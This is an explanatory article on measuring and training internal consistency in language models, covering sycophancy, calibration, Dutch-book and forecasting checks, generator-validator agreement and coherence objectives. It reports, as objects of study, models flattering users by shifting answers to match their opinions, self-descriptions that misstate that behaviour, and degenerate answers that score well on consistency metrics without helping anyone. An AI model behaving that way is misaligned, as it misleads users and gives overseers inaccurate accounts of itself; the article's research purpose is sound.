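# Measuring internal consistency as a training objective for language models

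## What it means to train a model for consistency

Internal consistency is the degree to which a language model's answers, self-descriptions or internal states fit together, judged without an answer key. Developers usually train language models by scoring one answer at a time, either against a written example or against a judgement of which answer people prefer. Training for internal consistency scores related answers together and rewards the model when they agree. Some researchers want this so that a model will give the same account of the world to everyone who asks. Others want to train models on questions that nobody has written correct answers for. It is still unclear whether a model trained this way comes to report what it has learned or only becomes more consistent in giving the answers people like.

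### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a program that takes in some text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.33. To produce text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats. If "the" then has a probability of 0.77 after "all", the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length, so a language model also defines a probability distribution over whole answers, where p(y | x) is the probability of answer y given question x.

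Each answer is a draw from this distribution, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable next word, which is called greedy decoding.

The probabilities come from pretraining. The developer runs billions of words through the model, most of them from the web, and after each prediction adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It also learns a good deal about the world, since predicting the next word of a sentence about square roots or novelists takes some knowledge of the subject.

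A base model is trained to continue text, so it may not follow an instruction. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with another request, to explain gravity. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as instructions paired with good responses. A user can get part of the same effect by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. These in-context examples don't change the model's weights, and their influence ends with the conversation. They seem mainly to show the model the task and the format, and even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

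Most developers then train the model on preferred answers. People or another model choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and training makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The chosen answer can be false, as is one that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce about whether ketchup is a smoothie.

### Two users ask about MSG

Scoring each answer separately misses contradictions between answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Position* with the example of MSG (monosodium glutamate), a flavour enhancer with a disputed reputation. When one user suggests that MSG is safe and just adds flavour, the model says yes, it is totally safe. When another user suggests that MSG is harmful, the model says yes, you should not eat too much of it.

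A rater who sees only one of the two conversations has little reason to object to it, since the answer is polite and on topic, and the user will probably like it. The fault appears only when someone compares the two and notices that the answers differ because of the users' opinions, not because of anything about MSG. This is usually called sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want.

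An expert on food safety could have caught the bad answer without comparing it with others. But expert raters are scarce, and for some questions nobody knows the correct answer. Comparing answers is useful because it can expose a fault to someone who does not know the truth about MSG.

Pres and colleagues propose building the comparison into training with a consistency function, written φ, which takes a set of related questions and the model's answers and scores how well the answers fit together. The agreeable pair of answers gets a low score. In their example of a consistent pair, the model tells the first user yes but warns that too much is still not good, and it tells the second that research actually shows MSG to be safe. Some raters would mark down the second answer because it corrects the user.

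### Consistency, accuracy, confidence and calibration

That comparison doesn't require knowing whether MSG is harmful. A model that told both users MSG was harmful would also satisfy the rule, even though both answers would be wrong. Measuring accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, does by contrast require an answer key.

If two answers contradict each other, at most one is true, so a model's accuracy on contradictory pairs cannot exceed one half. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two answers that agree can both be false. It could still be a useful sign of accuracy if a model's wrong answers tended to differ from one another while its correct answers matched. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song, et al., 2024) proposes a hypothesis of this kind, called "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness".

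Models repeat many of their mistakes when asked the same question again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared each model's greedy answer to a question with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the larger models' mistakes.

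This undermines any method that treats agreement as a sign of truth. Tan and colleagues tested an error detector that measures how widely a model's sampled answers vary, using science questions and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The detector scored 0.88 on errors where the wrong answers varied, but 0.46 on self-consistent errors, where the model repeated the same wrong answer. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Using a different model helped more, because two models rarely make the same self-consistent error. Of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong, a large Llama model consistently gave the same wrong answer to only 9.6%.

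Newer models show something similar. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property and then judge whether their own output had it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. Some models answered the original correctly and rewrote it properly, but then failed to pick "none of the above". Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after an adjustment for benchmark scores. This association across ten models in one field does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does make consistency a poor proxy for reliability when choosing a medical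 model.

Confidence is the probability a model gives to an answer, or the percentage it states when asked. Suppose the model in the MSG example gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for each user. It is highly confident both times, but its answers conflict. Another model might give 0.6 to "MSG is safe" and 0.4 to "MSG is not safe". That model is unsure but consistent, because its two probabilities sum to 1.

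Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the example of a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Checking calibration also requires an answer key, which in this example is a record of whether it rained.

A calibrated model can still give different answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. (The real date is in autumn.) Suppose a model has no evidence about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence in any date is 1 in 365 and it is right 1 time in 365. Yet three sampled answers will all be different more than 99% of the time. If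 a developer trains this model to always give the same arbitrarily chosen date, agreement between samples rises to 100%, but expected accuracy stays at 1 in 365. The model is then badly calibrated, because it assigns a probability close to 1 to a guess.

Ordinary training can also do some of this damage. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

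### Four uses of "self-consistency"

Researchers use "consistency", "self-consistency" and "internal consistency" loosely. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition, and some definitions that contradict one another. Most of the confusion arises because researchers compare different things.

Some measures compare a model's answers to different but related questions, as in the MSG example. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines self-consistency as the absence of contradictions and tests for it on very simple material, such as the order of points on a line or the relations in a family tree. All the smaller models tested were highly inconsistent, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, strong models at the time, were not fully consistent. *On the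 Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) applies the idea to opinions. It groups questions that ought to draw the same view and reports the share of answers on the more common side, so the answers 1, 1, 2, 1 give an "internal consistency rate" of 75%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 50% on atheism and on democracy, the lowest possible rate when answers fall on two sides. If option 1 stands for the same view in every question in a group, a model that always picks option 1 scores 100%.

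Others ask the model the same question many times and compare the answers. Self-consistency is also the name of a technique, which *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes as sampling n responses and returning the most frequent answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measures self-consistency as the total probability a model places on its most likely answer. If 7 of 10 sampled responses end in "42", the estimate is 0.7. Greedy decoding raises this figure to nearly 1 without changing the model, and Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can make a model look less consistent than it is, so the figure means little unless the temperature is reported with it. The measure also doesn't detect sycophancy, because the model in the MSG example could score perfectly by giving each user the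 same answer every time, yet still contradict itself between users.

Another kind of consistency, which Pres and colleagues call meta-level consistency, is between a model's description of itself and its behavior. If a model describes itself as never changing an answer to please anyone, the two MSG conversations show that the description is false. Meta-level consistency is easy to confuse with stability, but a model can give the same wrong explanation of itself every time. Novikova and colleagues distinguish explanations that stay the same when the input varies from faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

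The last group of researchers studies the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. Liang and colleagues use "internal consistency" for agreement at any of three levels: the text of the response, the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) and the activations. "Internal" can therefore refer to the network's hidden workings or, more broadly, to any comparison in which both sides come from the model, without an answer key. The broader meaning covers all four uses.

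### Consistency as an end and as a means

Researchers also differ on what the consistency is for. A developer may want it as a property of the finished model, so that two patients with the same symptoms and different hunches get the same advice. Training then succeeds if the model's answers agree on new pairs of questions and are still useful. The test has to include usefulness because "it depends" is consistent with almost anything. Giving that reply to both MSG users would be a degenerate solution, meaning that it scores well on the measure without helping either of them. Pres and colleagues do not argue for perfectly consistent models, and they anticipate the danger that models may become too cautious ever to contradict themselves. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model may drift from its starting point.

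Consistency can also be a means to accuracy, by supplying training labels where people have provided none. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies to training the technique of sampling many answers and choosing the most consistent one. In the simplest version, if 7 of 10 samples end in "42", the model trains on "42" as a pseudo-label, which is a label it produced itself and nobody has checked. Developers judge success by accuracy on questions with known answers, and would not much mind if a more accurate model were no more consistent than before. Self-consistent errors are more harmful in this role because each one becomes a wrong label that the model learns from.

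Whether consistency is treated as an end or a means also affects which side of a mismatch training should change. For example, a model may say that it never flatters when it does. Training can change the description to fit the behaviour, which Pres and colleagues class as a self-description objective, or change the behaviour to fit the description, which they class as self-alignment. Both remove the inconsistency, but only the second, if it works, stops the model from flattering.

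Anyone who proposes to train a model for consistency therefore has to answer three questions. How can a rule measure the fit between answers when nobody supplies the right ones, without giving the top score to "it depends"? What does the rule detect that a reward model (a model trained on judgements of which output is better, then used to score new outputs) would miss? And does the training avoid teaching the model to imitate preferred answers? A model might tell both users that MSG is safe because the evidence in its training text supports that answer, or because raters tended to like it, and its replies would look the same in either case.

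## Measuring consistency with rules that link answers

Before anyone can score the two MSG conversations, they have to say which questions belong together and how the answers should relate. Pres and colleagues put this in a general form. For questions x₁ to xₙ and answers y₁ to yₙ, the simplest version of φ depends on a relation R between the questions and a relation S between the answers:

φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) = 0 if R(x₁, …, xₙ) implies S(y₁, …, yₙ), and −1 if it does not.

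In the MSG example, R is true when two prompts contain the same question but reveal different user opinions, and S is true when two answers mean the same thing. The prompts that produce the flattering answers satisfy R, but the answers do not satisfy S, so the pair scores −1. A question about MSG and a question about the moon landing do not satisfy R, so φ is 0 whatever the model answers. Since each answer is a random draw, the training objective is to maximise the average of φ over many draws.

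Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had already used such rules to find mistakes in answers that nobody can check directly. They choose rules that the correct answers must obey, whatever those answers are. A model that breaks a rule has therefore given at least one wrong answer, although the broken rule alone does not identify which one. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling cannot change who is winning, yet rotating or mirroring a position changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%.

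### Answers that should stay the same and answers that should change

The chess rule is an invariance, meaning that a given change to the question should not affect the answer. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, and g(x) is the rewritten question, then f(g(x)) should equal f(x). In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model should give the same forecast when asked in two different wordings whether Cavendish bananas will fall below 50% of global banana exports by 2035.

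Equivariance means that changing the question should change the answer in a corresponding way. If f gives the model's answer to a question x, g is the change to the question, and g′ is the corresponding change to the answer, then f(g(x)) should equal g′(f(x)). Pres and colleagues imagine training a model to accept a new fact, that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. In this example, R is true when two statements contradict each other, and S is true when the model's verdicts on them contradict each other.

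This rule works because training has already fixed one of the verdicts as "true". It would fail on an arbitrary pair of contradictory statements, because both can be false. A model that correctly rejects both "the capital of Australia is Sydney" and "the capital of Australia is Melbourne" would score −1. The rule is reliable only if one statement is known to be true or if each is the exact negation of the other.

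A model that gives the same reply to everything passes every invariance check, so catching it requires an equivariance check. A simple equivariance check is to insert "not" into a prompt. A model that completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" should complete "the capital of France is not" with something else. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. Six open models were also less likely to change an answer the more confident they had been in it. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, so the main failure was keeping the original answer.

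### Betting against a model's probabilities

Probabilities allow more exact rules. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to an event happening and 0.50 to it not happening. Each probability can be treated as the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1.00 if the statement is true. Someone who sells the model both tickets collects $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the seller pays out $1.00 and keeps $0.20. If the two probabilities summed to less than 1, someone could profit by buying both tickets from the model.

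A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money in every outcome. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it fits some probability distribution. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this result to score probabilities by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. In the ticket example, the bettor splits a one-dollar stake between the two tickets and makes $0.10. The score also measures how far the probabilities are from being consistent, since lowering each by 0.10 gives 0.60 and 0.40, which sum to 1.

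A consistent forecast can still be inaccurate. The pairs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9) both sum to 1, so they are equally consistent under this check, and only the outcome can show which is more accurate. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 and a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.01.

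A model can also pass the negation check by giving the uninformative answer 0.5 to every question. But its answers about three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, such as a home win, a draw and an away win, would then sum to 1.5. Someone who sold it all three tickets would collect $1.50 and pay out $1.00. The three-way question catches this degenerate solution, but no set of such questions can catch all of them. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

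### Checks on forecasts

These rules are suited to testing forecasts because the correct answers aren't known yet. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on negation, on paraphrase, on quantities that can only move one way (the 100-metre world record cannot get slower) and on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. They scored violations from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of the negation tests, 12.5% of the paraphrase tests, 16.0% of the one-way tests and 58.8% of the Bayes tests. The Bayes figure is hard to compare with the others because the Bayes score is the square root of the gap, so a gap of only 0.05 counts as strong.

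Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced these separate scales with a common unit, the profit a bettor could guarantee against a particular kind of automated market that uses the model's probabilities as prices. If the model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the score is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For a consistent pair, q equals 1 − p, so the sum inside the logarithm is 1 and the score is 0. The pair (0.70, 0.50) scores about 0.043. The formula penalizes errors more heavily near 0 and 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10, but they score about 0.010 and 0.057. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction platforms.

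They ran ten checks on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions from prediction platforms and questions a model had written from news articles. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The table also shows whether a forecaster could pass by answering 0.5 to every question.

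| Check | Condition | Always 0.5 | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) lies between P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0) and the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
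| Or | P(A or B) lies between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum (or 1) | passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
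| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Giving the same answer to every question passes seven of the ten checks. Scores on the other three best predicted accuracy on the news questions, while better scores on the negation check went with lower accuracy there. A single consistency score can therefore mean very different things depending on which checks it includes.

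Even the high correlations do not show that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and they tested only a small selection of forecasters. They also wrote a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its probabilities with consistent ones. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

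An example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why repairs like these may add little. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, but the rule linking them doesn't show which one to trust. The smallest repair sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the repair worsens the first forecast, which was exactly right, although the total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025 because the second forecast improves by more.

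Yuan and colleagues got that information from the reasoning that a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 wrote alongside each probability. Applying the smallest repair to its forecasts removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A language model with no training for the task also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. A model trained on both real outcomes and consistency improved the score the most, by 9.3%, and removed most but not all of the violations. Without the forecaster's written reasoning, its improvement shrank to 2.7%.

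### Results on newer models

Newer models pass many simple checks but fail when the questions have more parts. The GPT-5.1 forecaster had an average squared error of 0.047 on negation (a typical gap of about 0.22) and 0.224 on sets of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes (a typical gap of about 0.47).

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for 14 probabilities about a stock's next-day return. They asked each question in a separate conversation, as if different users were asking. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (rank correlation 0.91), but the Brier scores differed little and some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

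They then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Inconsistency rose when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. It rose most when the user expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A rule about probabilities can thus detect something close to sycophancy, even though no two of the questions were the same. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the profit to nearly zero, so the model could answer consistently when it saw the related questions together.

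*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on a harder rule, the law of total probability. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the total implied by its other answers.

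The probabilities that each model gave to the possible states, such as careful and careless, nearly always summed to about 1. On the full rule, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger errors that persisted when Potash reworded the question. Within every model, answers that were more inconsistent also tended to be further from the truth. This is partly arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart cannot both be close to the right one, but it makes a large gap a useful warning sign. A user cannot reliably fix the error by switching to the total implied by the other answers, because that total was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

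### Whether a model endorses its own answers

Generator–validator consistency is the degree to which a model accepts its own answers when asked to judge them. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, cite a version of ChatGPT that answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 and then marked "7+8=15" as false. The obvious measure is the share of its own answers that a model approves, but a model that approves every answer would score 100%.

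Li and colleagues closed this loophole by randomizing the tasks. In some, they randomly asked the model for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, and counted it as consistent if it later approved the correct one or rejected the wrong one. In others, they asked it to choose between its own answer and an alternative, shown in random order. A model that always says "true" or always picks option A then scores about 50%. GPT-4 scored 76% on average, ranging from 95% on trivia to 52% on a task where it had to stay in character. Fine-tuning the open model Alpaca-30B on cases where its answers and later judgements agreed raised its consistency from 60% to over 90%. It also improved the model's answers and judgements on average, without any labelled data.

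This measure covers only the answers a model produces. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the two roles over a list of candidate answers. For each candidate, it computes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of the model producing it and of the model answering "yes" to it, then measures the correlation between the two. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answered yes when asked whether poodles are mammals but was unlikely to complete "a poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". It also completed "olives are a kind of" with "fruit" but answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

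Their method trains the model so that its "yes" judgements rank answers in the same order as its probabilities of producing them. On word categories such as these, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94 with little loss of accuracy. On trivia it rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but Gemma became much worse at ranking correct answers highly. Its ranking score fell from 52.8 to 9.6, where 100 means the correct answer always comes first. Two Llama models showed little such damage. The method rewards agreement between the answers the model tends to produce and those it judges correct, so it cannot favour a true answer over a merely likely one.

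### Choices behind a score

The result depends largely on which relations are chosen. Under Andrews and Sarkar's measure, adding questions to a set can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so scores are comparable only when the questions are the same. Fluri and colleagues mostly chose rules that always hold, so that every violation is a real mistake, and accepted that they would miss other mistakes. Wording also matters, because a carelessly worded negation check may measure sycophancy more than logic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that a question such as "Is it not correct that…?" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, and uses "Is it false that…?" instead.

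Measuring consistency also requires deciding whether two answers match. A program can check that probabilities sum to 1. For text, Pres and colleagues suggest matching the strings or using a language model. String matching takes little compute but treats "yes" and "yes, it is safe" as different answers. A language model can look past the wording, but it makes mistakes too. Pres and colleagues also warn that a φ learned from human feedback would inherit the weaknesses of that feedback, including people's readiness to accept plausible explanations.

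The number of samples can change what φ measures. Suppose a model answers "safe" to the MSG question with probability 0.6 and "harmful" with probability 0.4, regardless of the user's opinion. If φ compares one sampled answer for each user, the answers will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and φ will average −0.48. Training on that score would make the model overconfident, as in the birthday example. Comparing the two probability distributions avoids this.

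Repeated sampling can also separate unstable answers from contradictory ones. Potash asked some questions in three wordings. A gap that is positive in one wording and negative in another is noise that averaging will shrink, while a gap that stays the same in all three is a real contradiction. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. After Potash removed the noise, GLM's gap fell to 0.11, which could be due to chance, while Gemini's was 0.28. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests of GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging made little difference.

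Finally, some answers should differ between users. A vegan and a meat-eater who ask what to cook should not get the same recipe. Pres and colleagues handle such cases by including the user's declared values in the question, and they say users should supply this information themselves. Answers must then agree among users who share those values but may differ between groups whose values conflict. In the MSG example, a user's hunch that MSG is harmful should not change the answer, but a user's report of feeling ill after eating it might. Logic doesn't determine which facts about a user are relevant, so the person who writes R has to decide.

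### Whether φ only moves the difficulty

Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the problem, because developers must now specify good relations between answers, and collect sets of questions that satisfy them, instead of specifying good answers. They reply that the new task is easier. Saying how two answers should relate takes less knowledge than writing either one, and judging whether two answers fit together is easier than producing a pair that does. Training also only has to select among behaviours the model already has. Language models can therefore do much of this work, both proposing related questions and judging the answers.

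The evidence supports this reply for simple logical relations. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the related questions for their forecasts and had a language model check them. The checker approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations and 369 of 404 sets of exclusive outcomes. The researchers then reviewed 50 approved groups of each type and found no errors. The reply is weaker for relations like those in the MSG example, where someone has to decide what is relevant before a model can judge anything.

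It also leaves open whether a manageable number of rules is enough. Pres and colleagues hope that training on some relations will make models more consistent on others, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow new ones. In attempts by Fluri and colleagues and by Paleka and colleagues, gains on one check did not carry over to others, but neither group changed the model's weights. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random during training, or having an adversary look for the ones the model will fail. Fluri and colleagues tried such a search on Leela, and it found up to nine times as many serious inconsistencies as random sampling.

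## Measuring consistency as joint predictability

The checks above all need someone to specify how related answers should fit together. Another family of measures relies mostly on a pretrained model instead, and counts a set of answers as consistent if they are predictable together under that model. Nobody has to write a rule that "MSG is safe" conflicts with "MSG is harmful", because a model trained on enough text about MSG should assign the second statement a lower probability when it follows the first. This model is called the prior, and it can be different from the model that wrote the answers.

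### Two formulas

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels by mutual predictability. Take a set D of questions x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, such as claims marked true or false. Hide one label, put all the other questions and labels in the prompt as solved examples, and record the probability that the prior gives to the hidden label. Repeat this for every label and add up the logarithms:

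MP(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, every other pair in D).

The score reaches its maximum of 0 when every label can be predicted with certainty from the others. A high score is meant to show that the labels all express one concept represented in the prior, such as mathematical correctness.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, use a similar sum, which they call coherence. They put the questions in some order and predict each answer only from the ones before it:

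χ(D) = Σᵢ log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, pairs 1 to i − 1).

Joint predictability conditions each answer only on earlier answers, following the chain rule of probability, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The first answer is scored without the others, each later answer adds only what the earlier ones did not already imply, and the total is the log-probability of the whole set. Mutual predictability counts the connection between two answers twice, once in each direction, so it is not the log-probability of the set. It suits Wen and colleagues' goal of finding labels that the model can infer from one another, and it never has to score a label without the others as context.

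The choice also affects how much computation is needed. A language model that reads a list of answers from start to finish computes coherence in a single pass, while mutual predictability needs a separate prompt for each label. Qiu and colleagues say this is why Wen and colleagues' method is limited to tasks with a few possible labels. They also point out that philosophers have had a similar dispute about reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree. Some philosophers object that letting every belief support every other is circular.

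Neither formula needs a separate test of whether two answers match. If the prior treats "yes" and "yeah" as interchangeable, they get similar probabilities and similar scores. But each extra word multiplies in another probability below 1, so a bare "yes" tends to score better than a careful paragraph. By the chain rule, the order of the questions shouldn't affect coherence, but a real language model gives somewhat different probabilities when its examples are shuffled. Qiu and colleagues have no bound on the resulting error.

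### Burgers and fries

In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the prior has to predict which sauce someone puts on a burger and which sauce the same person has with fries. It gives these probabilities to each combination:

| | Mayo on burger | Mustard on burger | Other on burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo with fries | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

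Mayo is the least likely answer to each question taken alone. Its probability is 0.30 for both, compared with 0.35 for mustard on the burger and 0.35 for ketchup with the fries. A model that answers each question separately and always picks a most likely answer will never choose mayo. But mayo for both is the most likely combination, because someone who has mayo on a burger is certain to have it with fries, while someone who has mustard on a burger might have anything but mayo with the fries. The coherence of mayo with mayo is log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, while that of mustard with ketchup is log₂ 0.175, or −2.51.

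Mutual predictability gives the same ranking here. Each mayo answer has a probability of 1 given the other, so the pair scores 0. Mustard and ketchup each have a probability of 0.5 given the other, so that pair scores −2 in base-2 logarithms.

The two measures can also disagree. Suppose, as a constructed example, that only three pairs of answers are possible, with P(x, x) = 0.01, P(y, y) = 0.60 and P(y, z) = 0.39. If either answer is x, the other must be x, so (x, x) gets a perfect mutual predictability score of 0. If the second answer is y, the first must be y, but if the first is y, the second is y with probability only 0.60/0.99, or 0.61, so (y, y) scores −0.72. Mutual predictability therefore ranks (x, x) above (y, y), even though (x, x) is 60 times less likely under the prior. Coherence ranks (y, y) higher, with −0.74 against −6.64.

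Something similar could happen with real labels. Suppose someone takes 100 correctly labelled claims and swaps "true" and "false" on all of them. The first few swapped labels are surprising under the prior and lower the coherence score, but later ones become predictable from the pattern. Mutual predictability scores each label given the other 99 swapped labels, so it never counts that initial surprise. A set of beliefs that is unlikely as a whole can therefore score very well on mutual predictability if each belief is easy to predict from the others.

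### One label for everything

Both measures can also reward a degenerate solution. Suppose the prior can predict each of 100 correct labels from the others with probability 0.9. Their mutual predictability is 100 × log₂ 0.9, or −15.2. If every label is "false" instead, the prior might predict each one with probability 0.99 because the pattern is obvious. This useless set scores −1.4. Coherence has the same weakness, except that the first few labels lower the score more.

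Wen and colleagues block this with a penalty for logical contradictions. They define a function c that equals 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 when they do not. I(D) is the sum of c over all pairs of labels, and the full score is

U(D) = α × MP(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much weight predictability gets. The rules behind c are very simple. For maths problems and factual questions, two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. For comparisons of chatbot responses, A cannot be better than B while B is better than A.

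The penalty matters more on some tasks than on others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, removing it made results only moderately worse, because the labels rarely collapsed to a single value. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, the labels almost always collapsed without it.

The rules still allow some wrong labels. Marking every answer to a maths problem as false does not break the rule that two answers cannot both be true. The comparison rule is stricter, since Wen and colleagues take it to mean that the two orderings must get opposite labels, but it still allows every label to be reversed. In their example, the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" should be true, and the same claims with the two sides exchanged should be false. Flipping all four labels breaks no rule, so only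 the prior, which reflects what "harmless" means, makes the correct labels more likely.

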